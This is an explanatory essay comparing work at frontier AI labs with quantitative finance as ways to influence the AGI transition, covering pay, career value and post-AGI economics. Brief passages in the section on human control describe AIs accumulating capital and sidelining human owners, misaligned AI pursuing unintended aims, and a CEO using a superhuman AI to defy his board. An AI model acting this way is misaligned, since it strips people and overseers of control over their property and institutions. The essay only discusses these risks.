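# Working at an AI lab or in quantitative finance as a route to influence before AGI: the case for, the case against, and how to judge an offer

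## The two careers and why people weigh them against each other

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do for pay. Definitions and forecasts vary, but a fair number of mathematicians, physicists and programmers now expect it within years. Some of them want to influence the transition, the years in which AI takes over most of this work and the institutions around it settle. Two kinds of job come up repeatedly in their discussions. One is at a frontier AI lab, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable AI models. People there work close to the technology. The other is at a quant firm, a trading firm or hedge fund such as Jane Street or Citadel Securities that makes its money from mathematical models. These jobs pay a great deal early in life, and the person can give the money away. The writer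 L Rudolf L has argued in a widely read essay that both paths waste the last period in which one individual can change much.

### What the employers do and whom they hire

A lab's product is a model, a program with a vast number of adjustable values. Staff train the model by running it over enormous quantities of text, code and images and adjusting the values to improve its predictions. Further training enables it to answer questions or write software, and the lab then sells access to it. Anthropic's customers mostly pay by usage, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* explains, and they brought in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year before. The company also has a declared public purpose, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to list its shares, gives as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term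 benefit of humanity".

"Working at a lab" can mean very different jobs. Capabilities staff make the models more powerful by planning larger training runs or finding better designs. Safety staff work on making a model do what its makers intend, understanding what goes on inside it, and testing it for dangerous abilities. Security staff guard the model's weights, the trained values that a thief could copy to obtain the model. Policy staff write the company's rules for releasing new systems and deal with governments. Others work in sales, finance, law, product design and marketing. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), judges that the main effect of the "vast majority" of lab jobs is to help the company succeed and to speed up AI.

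A quant firm buys and sells shares, bonds and other assets based on computed predictions. Suppose it estimates that a share is worth $100. It offers to buy at $99.99 and sell at $100.01, and earns two cents on each share it buys and sells at those prices. It loses money when the price moves before it can update its offers, so slightly better predictions are worth a great deal of money over millions of trades. Firms that trade with their own money in roughly this way include Jane Street, Hudson River Trading and Citadel Securities. Hedge funds such as Citadel, a separate company from Citadel Securities, invest clients' money and may hold their positions for longer.

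Quant firms hire for three main technical jobs. Researchers search data for patterns that predict prices, and check that each pattern holds in data they did not use to find it. Traders decide how much money to risk on the models and step in when a market behaves oddly. Engineers build the software, the fast hardware and the data centres. The work is less glamorous than the recruiting suggests. Davies writes in *Morning Coffee*, his column for a finance careers site, that a surprising proportion of it has always been checking datasets for bank holidays.

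Both employers want the same people because the core task is so similar. A language model predicts the next fragment of text, and a trading model predicts the next movement of a price. Both kinds of work involve fitting a large model to noisy data, telling real patterns from accidents, and making the calculation run quickly on thousands of chips. The overlap has grown as quant firms have taken up machine learning. According to McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked*, they now train their own language models and use them to draw trading signals from awkward material such as satellite images. Applicants don't need a background in finance. For its research internships, Susquehanna looks for doctoral candidates in quantitative fields such as mathematics, physics, computer science or economics, according to Entrepreneur's *Gen Z Workers Can Make $34,400 a Month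 Interning*.

### Pay in cash and pay in shares

First-year packages at quant firms for people with PhDs in machine learning and related fields typically run from $450,000 to $650,000 and can reach $800,000, according to one recruiting firm cited in *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* (Bloomberg, in The Business Times, October 2026). *The Million-Dollar Talent Wars for 20-Something Math Geniuses* (Wall Street Journal, in Hindustan Times, July 2026) puts standard entry-level packages at $350,000 to $500,000. In *Pay for electronic trading graduates is soaring*, McMurray (2026) reports anonymous insiders' claims of $1 million at Hudson River Trading and $850,000 at Jane Street for graduates starting in 2027, which neither firm confirmed. Recruiters and insiders tend to hear about the best offers, so the lower ranges are the safer guide. First-year pay is also unusual because it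 can include a one-off signing bonus, which may account for as much as $400,000 of the Hudson River figure.

For labs, the nearest comparable figure is the base salary of OpenAI's research scientists, which ranges from $245,000 to $685,000. *Here's How Much Money OpenAI Employees Make* (Shibu, 2026) draws this range from the visa filings that American employers must make when they hire foreign workers. The comparison is rough because the range covers people at every career stage and leaves out bonuses and shares, which can be the larger part of pay at a lab. Shibu also cites a Wall Street Journal figure of $1.5 million a year for the average OpenAI employee's stock award. Anthropic's filings leave out bonuses and shares too. Mint's *Anthropic's lowest-paid H-1B hire still earns over ₹1 crore* reports base pay of $112,778 to $500,000 for researchers in reinforcement learning (training by trial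 and reward) and $141,378 to $230,000 for accountants.

OpenAI's British subsidiary gives a fuller picture of pay because it has to publish accounts. Dagens PS, a Swedish business publication, calculates in *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* that the subsidiary's 110 staff in 2025 averaged just under £791,000 in salary and just over £1.5 million in shares. That average is a poor guide to what a newcomer would be offered. The largest packages go to researchers on the most advanced models, according to Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026), and the London office also employs sales and marketing teams who presumably earn much less. For people on training schemes, however, quantitative finance pays more. Susquehanna pays its doctoral interns $34,400 for four weeks, while OpenAI pays participants $18,300 a month, according to Herald Business's *'A $1M starting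 salary?*.

An employee can spend or donate a salary as soon as it arrives, but shares in an unlisted company have only a paper value until somebody buys them. In practice, OpenAI's staff can sell theirs only at special sales that the company arranges. Employees also have to earn their shares over time, which is called vesting. Most of Anthropic's stock units, which are promises of shares, require four years of service and also depend on the company's stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. Anthropic's listing could release large sums for charity, but not all at once. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* describes lock-up terms under which eligible holders may transfer up to 10 per cent of the covered shares from the first day of trading and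 a further 35 per cent after the annual results.

In a hypothetical case, a quant firm offers $600,000 in cash for the first year, and a lab offers a salary of $300,000 plus shares worth $1.2 million today, vesting evenly over four years. Both offers are worth $600,000 on paper for the first year, before tax. But at the end of that year the quant recruit has it all in cash, while the lab recruit has $300,000 in cash and a block of shares that she may be unable to sell. If the share price has risen by 70 per cent, as OpenAI's valuation did between October 2025 and March 2026, those shares are worth $510,000. If it has halved, they are worth $150,000. Someone who means to give money away soon should discount the lab's offer, and someone who expects AI companies to keep growing may prefer it.

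### The contest for staff in 2026

Quant firms have responded to the labs by spending money and offering conditions closer to those of a university. Qube Research & Technologies sponsors more than 70 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers. G-Research, a London firm of about 1,000 people, funds 43 PhD students at eight British universities and 36 researchers in a European machine-learning network. It says it does not expect them to join the firm or work on anything useful to finance, but hopes the funding will give it a good name among future recruits. Hudson River Trading, XTX Markets and Optiver have AI labs. CFM, a Paris hedge fund, has a laboratory whose staff publish research and face no pressure to produce trading models. The Business Times also found that nearly half of the top-tier sponsors of this December's NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, are financial firms.

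People move in both directions between AI labs and quantitative finance. Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI, and researchers from the hedge fund Two Sigma have gone to Anthropic. Moves from labs to finance are rarer, although a few Google DeepMind scientists have joined Jump Trading and Citadel Securities. Citadel, the hedge fund, has extended its search to researchers at Google DeepMind, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push* in September 2026, though the report names no one who has moved. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading hires former D.E. Shaw researcher from OpenAI* reports that Anthony Forte, an engineer, left OpenAI for Hudson River Trading.

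Recruits also have reasons other than pay. Andrew Lai, who has a doctorate in machine learning from MIT, told the Wall Street Journal that he chose Optiver mainly because he could see the results of his research sooner, and that pay came second. Daniel Wu, who joined a quant firm after graduating from Stanford in 2021, said that most of his peers now prefer Anthropic or OpenAI for the chance to shape the technology. Jump Trading's chief technology officer pitches the difficulty of the problem, because a market changes as soon as someone learns to predict it, whereas nobody alters a language to confuse a translation program.

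Competition for graduates also makes them choose earlier. Hindustan Times reports that Optiver hires 70 per cent of its graduates through summer internships and eventually wants to hire all of them that way, which lets it sign people a year or more before they finish their degrees. Many candidates will therefore face the choice at 20 or 21, before they have seen any other kind of work.

### From earning to give to work on AI risk

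People compare these jobs by their effect on the world largely because of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The charity 80,000 Hours grew out of the movement in Oxford in 2011 and became known in its early years for promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the pay. A trader who gave away half her income could cover the salaries of several charity workers, and trading firms were an obvious choice for the movement's mathematicians.

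By the middle of the decade, 80,000 Hours had come to think most people should look for work that is useful in itself and only a minority should earn to give. Over the same years, a growing part of the movement came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest risks to humanity, so jobs in AI safety, some of them at labs, became the natural form of direct work. 80,000 Hours now describes the question of whether to take a lab job as "complicated". It thinks a lab is the best place for some of its readers, but that some lab roles may be extremely harmful.

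Shorter AGI forecasts then changed the comparison. Forecasts of a few years began to spread well beyond specialists after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, though the guide's 2024 revision still called it plausible that the labs would reach their goal "potentially in the next few decades". Earning to give was advice for a forty-year career, and a person who expects AGI in five years has to ask what either job can achieve in that time.

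### Four routes to influence

In this debate, influence means a person's effect on how the transition goes. People can have influence in four ways, which examples from a school can illustrate. A teacher who gets a struggling child to read has an effect through her work. Her colleague on the committee that picks the reading scheme has a say in decisions, and may affect every child in the school without teaching any of them. A former pupil who pays for the library's books has an effect through money. A teacher who becomes a school inspector after ten years uses skills and standing she built up earlier, and head teachers listen to her because she has done the job. Careers advisers call such skills and standing, together with contacts and savings, career capital.

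A lab job can in principle offer all four. A safety researcher may find a fault in a model, argue against its release, donate part of her shares, and later advise a government, drawing on what she learned. At a quant firm, the first two routes are mostly closed as far as AI is concerned, because trading does not direct the labs' work and traders have no part in the labs' decisions. The case for going there has to rest on money and career capital.

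### What one hire changes

People easily overrate what they add by taking a job, because they count everything they do in it. Suppose Ana and Ben are the finalists for one opening on a lab's safety team. In a year, Ana would find ten serious faults in the lab's models and Ben would find eight. If Ana takes the job, she adds two to the number of faults found, because Ben would have found eight if she had declined.

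Ana's marginal contribution is the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what happens if she doesn't, including what she and Ben would each do otherwise. Suppose Ana's alternative is a government testing institute, where she would find five faults that everyone else would miss, and Ben will leave the field if the lab turns him down. If Ana takes the lab job, she finds ten faults and Ben finds none. If Ben takes it, he finds eight and Ana finds five at the institute, for a total of thirteen. Ana is the better candidate, but accepting the job lowers the total by three. If the lab would otherwise leave the post empty, she should accept, because she would find ten faults there and only five at the institute.

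Much therefore depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work equally well. People sometimes excuse harmful work by saying that another applicant would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours finds this excuse weak because an offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and because high salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent. The second reason is weaker than the first, because when the stakes are high enough, an employer gains by paying a huge premium for someone only slightly better than the runner-up. At a trading firm, for example, a single star's algorithm can earn hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times.

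For a donor, the benefit is simpler to calculate. If Ana takes a trading job at $600,000 and gives away $200,000, and the next candidate would have given nothing, then nearly all of the $200,000 is her marginal contribution, since the firm would have made much the same trades without her. She has to weigh that against what she would otherwise have done with her working hours.

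## The argument against both paths and the economics behind it

The best-known objection to both careers comes at the end of L Rudolf L's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay mostly about economics. He wrote it in response to people who had told him that money would stop mattering after AGI. He thinks it will matter more. He uses "capital" to mean both money and the things that produce goods and services, such as factories, data centres and software. His argument is about what he calls labour-replacing AI, which does most of the tasks people are now paid for better, faster or more cheaply than they do.

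### The argument in six premises

1. Money is bad at buying the best people. Rich buyers often can't tell who is talented, few such people exist, and many of those few care about something other than pay.
2. Labour-replacing AI removes these obstacles, because anyone with enough computing power can run copies of the same star researcher, and the copies will work on whatever the buyer wants.
3. Money will therefore turn into results far more directly than it does today.
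4. Most people's power comes from their work. Employers have to pay them, and governments have to look after them because the economy and the army depend on them. That leverage goes once AI does the work.
5. People who start without money or office can now change the world through exceptional work, for instance by founding a company or making a discovery. AI will outdo them at nearly all of it.
6. Governments are unlikely to level fortunes afterwards.

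He concludes that people who own a lot of capital when labour-replacing AI arrives will keep a lasting advantage, and that nobody will be able to work their way up to join them.

L Rudolf L's main evidence that it is hard to buy talent comes from the rocket industry. Jeff Bezos had $4.7 billion in 2000, the year he started Blue Origin. SpaceX started two years later and had much less money for most of its history. The two companies now employ about 11,000 and 13,000 people, yet SpaceX has dominated its rival, and L Rudolf L finds it hard to see what Bezos could have done about it. He also cites the Wright brothers, who beat Samuel Langley's well-funded flying project with the resources of a bicycle shop.

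These are cases in which the poorer side won, and a fair test would also count those in which it lost. Quant firms are an awkward example for him, because they have bought a good deal of mathematical talent with packages of half a million dollars. He mentions in passing that he has watched them do this to Britain's best science graduates. The people who are hard to buy seem to be mainly a few at the very top who are set on doing one particular thing. His argument probably needs only this weaker premise, because those are the people who now overturn established fortunes.

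If every rich buyer can run copies of the same star researcher, the advantage goes to whoever can pay for the most chips. But if the company that trains the best model keeps it for its own use, money alone won't buy the same results. That company's owners and managers would then hold the lasting advantage, and other rich people would have a much smaller one.

### Why governments might stop investing in people

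L Rudolf L later worked a version of the essay into a series called The Intelligence Curse, which develops the point about lost leverage. The name alludes to the resource curse, the economists' term for the poor record of many countries that live off oil or minerals. A government that depends on taxes from its workers has good reason to educate them, keep them healthy and let them trade freely, but one that lives off oil has much less reason to, because a few thousand engineers can keep the revenue flowing. According to the series, AGI would put every government and large company in the same position as the oil state. They could get goods, revenue and soldiers from machines, so they would lose their incentive to spend on people, and people would have no wages to live on.

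Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* describes one way the wages could disappear. If AI workers multiply much faster than the factories, vehicles and other equipment they work with, each additional worker, human or AI, adds less to output. Hourly pay then falls too, possibly below what a person needs to live on.

The curse is an argument about incentives, but governments also act from law, habit and conviction. L Rudolf L's best case is a richer and more unequal Norway, in which the proceeds of AI reach everybody as oil money does there. Norway was already a democracy when it found its oil, and its voters had a say in how the money was used. He thinks democracy is the best thing in humanity's favour, but notes that only about 13 per cent of people live in a liberal democracy. He wants people to secure decent treatment while governments still need their work.

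His pessimism about reducing inequality comes from *The Great Leveler*, a history which found that large past reductions came from total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemics. That record is informative, but it comes entirely from economies that had to reward people for working.

### Why the essay doesn't advise getting rich

L Rudolf L writes that he will be "sad" if anyone takes a quant job as a result of reading him, yet his premises seem to support taking one. If money will soon buy almost anything and human work will earn almost nothing, a gifted 22-year-old should apparently sell her work while somebody still wants it, and few employers pay more than quant firms.

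He is milder and more specific about labs. He imagines someone who was about to do something ambitious about AI but instead joins Anthropic to build safe personal capital while doing the work slightly better than the next hire would have. He can't fault that person much, but he will still be "slightly sad". The remark doesn't apply to a researcher who joins because she thinks the work is the most useful she could do, or to someone who had no ambitious plan to give up. The essay is therefore a weaker case against lab jobs in general than its reputation suggests.

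L Rudolf L resolves the tension by looking at the timing. His premises imply that work will lose its power later, but it has plenty now. The economist Robin Hanson calls the present the "dreamtime", a term from Aboriginal myth, meaning a period when the world's future order and values are not yet fixed. These may be the last years in which a person without a fortune can change much, and L Rudolf L thinks it a pity to use them to accumulate money. He worries about a static society with a permanent ruling class, and wants people to use their remaining leverage to prevent it rather than to join the future rich.

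This is consistent, but the advice doesn't follow from the six premises alone. They imply that a dollar will buy more after AGI than before, but they don't establish how much a saver's dollars will buy once everyone else's have grown too, or whether the project she gives up would have worked. L Rudolf L needs two more claims. The first is that what a salaried person can save will matter little beside the fortunes of the time, which is probably true for most people, given the calculation below. The second is that the reader has a real chance of affecting how things settle, which varies enormously from person to person. An engineer with a workable plan, a co-founder and some funding has good reason to follow his advice. A graduate who knows only that she wants to do something big has less reason, because high stakes are no evidence that she would succeed.

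In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Scott Alexander argues, half-jokingly, that the last chance to become rich is also the last chance to change the world. Anyone who could still change the world could find people willing to pay her to do it, or not to do it, and so could still become rich. The argument doesn't quite work, because campaigners and whistleblowers often change things that nobody would pay them to change. But it does show an inconsistency in people who believe the future is about to be decided and conclude that they should look after their savings.

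Two passages in L Rudolf L's essay support taking some lab jobs. In the first, he says that people with political skill should take it somewhere outside government where few others have it, and he gives Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as the example. He expects the rewards for winning an organisation's internal contests to rise once AI employees supply the technical knowledge. In the second, he imagines a static future in which one of the families that matter owes its standing to an uncle who was on OpenAI's technical staff. If he is right in either passage, some lab jobs bring influence that has little to do with the salary. He makes no similar case for quant firms.

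### What happens to capital when machines replace workers

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, also thinks that existing capital may matter more after AGI. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), he expects wages to collapse, leaving savings as an ordinary person's main protection. He suggests saving a lot and choosing investments that would gain from a boom. He also sees advantages in long-term fixed-rate debt, because borrowers would keep paying the old rate while their investments earned much more. Todd assumes that growth will be fast and will reach ordinary investors, that courts will still enforce contracts, and that taxes will leave savers most of their gains. He also recommends citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth from AGI, which suggests that a claim on a government could be worth as much as a claim on a company.

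The fullest economic argument is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster. They begin with Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless governments redistribute heavily, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because returns on capital fell and wages rose as the rich accumulated more of it, just as hammers lose value and hands gain it when there are too few hands to use the hammers. Capital's share of income in developed countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 per cent. They also cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labour, at least in the American economy.

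Under full automation, extra machines would stay useful however many there were, because robots could operate them. The share of income going to the machines' owners would approach 100 per cent, and income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of productive capital. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In America it is 0.42 for income, 0.75 for wealth, and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. Houses, which make up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, would gain little value from the boom.

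Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income might settle at a level such as 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich save at a higher rate and earn higher returns, the gap keeps widening. Large investors have an advantage because much of the fastest growth happens in private companies that small investors can't buy into. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today.

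Trammell and Patel then give advice that comes close to a financial case for joining a lab. They say a reader who wants a noticeable share of this future should start accumulating wealth early, get into private companies that own valuable AI know-how, and take unusually large risks. They warn that she will probably go bust. They calculate that in the long run nearly everything belongs to people who follow something close to the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible over many of them. On an even-money bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning, the rule is to stake 20 per cent of one's wealth. But someone who starts far behind and bets this way stays behind richer people who do the same.

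According to a footnote in the paper, an automated version of Jane Street might earn higher returns than other investors with the same budget until its private knowledge went out of date.

All of this assumes that machines can replace people in everything that matters, that growth comes from accumulating capital, that human property rights hold indefinitely, and that no government taxes large fortunes heavily. Trammell and Patel would like governments to impose such taxes. They expect redistribution to become easier in one way, because nobody will need high earnings as a reason to work hard, but harder in another, because higher returns let investors shift their wealth to low-tax countries faster. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent, she needs about a decade to have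 twice as much in the low-tax country, compared with a year at most at a return of 100 per cent.

### One million dollars saved in 2027

A calculation shows what such savings might amount to. Suppose a trader or a lab employee has $1 million invested in 2027, adds nothing and spends nothing. For round numbers, let the world's total wealth be $500 trillion and its population a steady 8 billion. She owns one part in 500 million. After *n* years her share is

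starting share × ((1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*))ⁿ

where *r* is the annual return she keeps after tax and *g* is the annual growth of the world's wealth. Let the world's wealth grow by 26 per cent a year for 20 years, which multiplies it by about 102. That is roughly the hundredfold growth that Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*, compares to the Industrial Revolution.

| What happens over 20 years | Her fortune | Her share of world wealth |
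|---|---|---|
| Her savings also grow by 26% a year | $102 million | 1 part in 500 million |
| Her savings grow by only 20% a year | $38 million | 1 part in 1.3 billion |
| Her savings grow by 26% a year, then a levy takes half of all wealth and divides it equally among everyone | $54 million | 1 part in 940 million |

If her savings keep pace, she becomes 102 times richer and owns the same share she started with. Somebody who had $100 billion in 2027 is still 100,000 times richer than she is. If her return is six points lower, perhaps because she can't buy into the fastest-growing companies, she is still very rich but has lost more than 60 per cent of her share. An annual tax that cut her return from 26 to 20 per cent while total growth stayed the same would leave her with the same reduced wealth and share. Alexander points out in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral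 Codex Ten) that enough taxation of this kind, by holding returns below growth, would eventually make everyone equal. He thinks governments are fairly likely to intervene in some such way.

The levy hardly affects the saver's comfort, but it matters a great deal to a person who had saved nothing, who receives $3.2 million. After the levy, the saver has only 17 times as much as that person. The holder of the $100 billion fortune also pays half, but he still has about 94,000 times as much as the saver. Reducing his advantage over her would take a steeply progressive tax, and her million dollars isn't enough to get one enacted.

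One commenter on *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* guesses that most readers could invest a six- or seven-figure sum before AGI, which would do little to offset the power of people with hundreds of billions if democracy failed. The commenter also argues that having $300,000 invested instead of $100,000 would make no measurable difference to the share of distant resources that a person or her descendants controlled.

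For some purposes, only the absolute sum matters. A person with $102 million could pay for a school, or for a lot of AI research into a rare disease, however rich her neighbours were. But if she wants to affect an election, a law or the control of a company, she will be competing with people whose budgets have also grown a hundredfold. Most of what people mean by influence over the AGI transition involves opponents of this kind. Many of the decisions she cared about will also have been made by the time her money has grown.

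### Whether human owners stay in control

The calculation assumes that she still owns her shares after 20 years and that owning them gives her some power. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), Beren Millidge questions the second assumption, even for a peaceful world with working markets. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy just before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within one or two centuries they were a minor force.

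Part of the trouble for landowners was that growth happened in factories and railways while their money was in farmland. They couldn't have bought a share of every new business, because many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their own profits. Landlords also didn't know how much a site was worth to a factory owner, so they couldn't charge the full amount, and the factory owner kept the difference. Millidge expects AIs that trade on their own account to build up capital in the same way, even if people own everything at the start.

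Small losses compound. If the original owners start with the whole economy and keep 99 per cent of their share in each round of growth, they own about half of it after 69 rounds. If they keep 50 per cent each round, they own less than 1 per cent after seven. Millidge thinks the real figure in today's economy is probably below 50 per cent, and fast growth makes the rounds shorter. This calculation is crude because it treats the whole stock of wealth as turning over each time. It also describes the owners as a group, and some individuals may do better. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* notes that some aristocrats became industrialists and did very well. Millidge expects people with capital to grow much richer while humanity's share of the economy shrinks.

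His other point is more damaging for anyone who wants influence. Shareholders have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more and focus on one company full time. If AIs that were faster and cleverer than their human overseers ran the companies, human owners could keep their legal title long after they had lost any practical say. Millidge's argument requires fast growth in new sectors and AIs that can act and hold wealth independently, but it doesn't require anyone to break the law or raise taxes.

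In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies to Trammell and Patel. He agrees that their conclusion follows from their premises but objects to several unstated ones, including that people survive and thrive, remain the main owners of capital, and can still make sensible investment decisions in a world of superior minds, and that everyone respects property claims of unlimited size. He thinks the question of whether AIs may own property is a trap, because they will out-invest people and end up with the capital if they may, and will find it very difficult to do business if they may not.

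Taxation has the same problem. Trammell and Patel think democracy could outlast the need for human workers, because power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and ordinary people may keep enough of that power to demand a say. Mowshowitz cites Jan Kulveit's reply that people's share of the useful capacity for violence would also fall to zero. Whoever held real power would then decide whether to redistribute anything, and everyone without capital would depend on charity.

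*On owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post, goes further, arguing that property rights depend on somebody's power to enforce them. The Aztecs owned their gold, but that didn't stop the Spanish from taking it. It also argues that a chief executive who personally controlled a superhuman AI would not step down just because the board produced a document requiring it.

Alexander answers in the comments that if AI is misaligned, pursuing aims its makers didn't intend, nobody gets anything. But he sees a strong possibility that companies will succeed in making AIs follow written instructions, such as serving users well and obeying national law. The present economic order could then grow into the next one, partly because nobody would have time to replace it. The post's author doubts that instructions designed for chatbots would hold for an AI much smarter than people, a technical question nobody can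 settle yet. On either view, her savings are worth something only if AI turns out to be safe, and by then most of what she might have wanted to influence has already gone well.

### The "permanent underclass" and what savings are for

Many people in the technology industry have drawn the opposite lesson from these essays. They fear that AI will do all the work within a few years, that nobody will be able to rise through talent or effort, and that people who haven't become rich by then will be stuck in a "permanent underclass". *Against the permanent underclass* describes acquaintances who feel they have to "get the bag" during their last years of earning power, some of whom see a job with shares in an AI company as the obvious way to do it. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* argues that if such a class comes about, shares in Anthropic or OpenAI won't keep anyone out of it, even billionaires.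 L Rudolf L has added a note to his essay saying that many readers misunderstood it, and that he was less concerned with inequality between people than with humanity's position as a whole.

Alexander thinks the fear is mostly confused, and in his Astral Codex Ten reply he considers two cases. If AI doesn't make human labour obsolete, people can go on working and no underclass of this kind appears. If AI does make it obsolete and the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Governments and donors would then have to redistribute about 1 per cent of all wealth to keep people with no savings as well off as they are today. He says that government in the United States already redistributes about 25 per cent of income, and charity about 2 per cent.

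L Rudolf L largely agrees about material comfort. He calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 per cent of it would give every person on Earth the equivalent of $500,000.

Alexander's arithmetic is reassuring, but less so than he suggests. His American figures come from a government that needs its workers, and the Intelligence Curse is the claim that this need will disappear. The figures also offer little comfort to people in poor countries, who have no vote where the wealth accumulates. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up, because they have mostly caught up by putting cheap labour to better use. Alexander's conclusion requires property rights that protect small shareholders, growth that reaches the ordinary stock market, and at least a little willingness to give.

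The one danger he does take seriously is that a person in an industry that AI transforms early could lose her income years before the boom makes redistribution cheap. He thinks it worth having savings for that period, and an ordinary professional can save that much without a job at Jane Street. For the longer term, a contributor to *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a rule of thumb, which is to multiply what you would otherwise save by the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time you plan to retire. Someone who puts that chance at 40 per cent would save 40 per cent as much, or somewhat more to be safe.

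Alexander also disputes that people need a job at an AI company to share in its success. Employees' advantage is their stock, but anyone can buy shares in Google, or in Amazon and Microsoft for indirect exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI. An outsider with 75 per cent of her money in Google is in the same position as a Google employee who never sold, and he advises both to diversify. Trammell and Patel could answer that the largest gains come while a company is still private. This was true for the first staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, but a recruit in 2026 receives shares in a company that investors already value very highly. Alexander also points out that IBM and Yahoo didn't gain as much from the computing revolution and the internet as people might have expected.

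Saving therefore makes sense for security, and a modest sum provides most of it. For influence after AGI, Alexander thinks that a literal oligarch would have some new options, but that going from a six-digit to an eight-digit fortune beforehand buys little except pride. The rules will probably matter more than the savings. In the AI 2040 Epilogue, a scenario of a future with immense wealth in space, people hold claims to galaxies and some buy up other people's, leaving a permanent underclass that is rich by present standards. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that the rich end up in control only because the rules let people trade their claims for assets on Earth. Someone who helped draft the rule on such trades would affect the outcome far more than someone who arrived later with a million dollars.

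## How much time the plan has to pay off

A safety researcher can do something useful in her first month. A trader needs years to build up savings and a civil servant needs years to earn promotions, and these help little with the AGI transition if the important decisions come first. Ten years of work towards a senior government post would look well judged if AGI arrived in 2045 but mostly wasted if it arrived in 2030. Anyone comparing these jobs therefore needs at least a vague idea of when AGI might arrive.

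### The forecasts and what they refer to

Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different events. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", defined as AI that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

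In August the AI Futures Project brought its dates slightly closer again and published a way to estimate them by hand. Suppose AI makes a company's programmers *u* times as fast, so the gain is *u* − 1, and suppose the gain doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo guesses that *u* is 2 today, that an automated coder corresponds to a *u* of 20, and that the gain doubles every five months. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for the automated coder.

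These inputs are uncertain. In an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought the true figure was higher because the keenest users were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the result by only a year, to May 2029. If the gain takes ten months to double, the date moves to early 2030. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the project's full model was too confident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. All the August forecasts assume that no government or company slows progress below the fastest pace technically feasible.

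OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This is a company target, not a forecast, and neither such a researcher nor an automated coder is yet AGI. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities and now expects it in 2028 or 2029, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). As recently as December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments take notice, and he still lists memory, reasoning and learning from new experience as unsolved problems.

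The furthest-off of the prominent dates is 2050, the median from an expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May. It is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The survey uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times what the person costs. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) contrasts this with the annual State of AI Report, whose latest edition predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, so nobody will know how to score the prediction.

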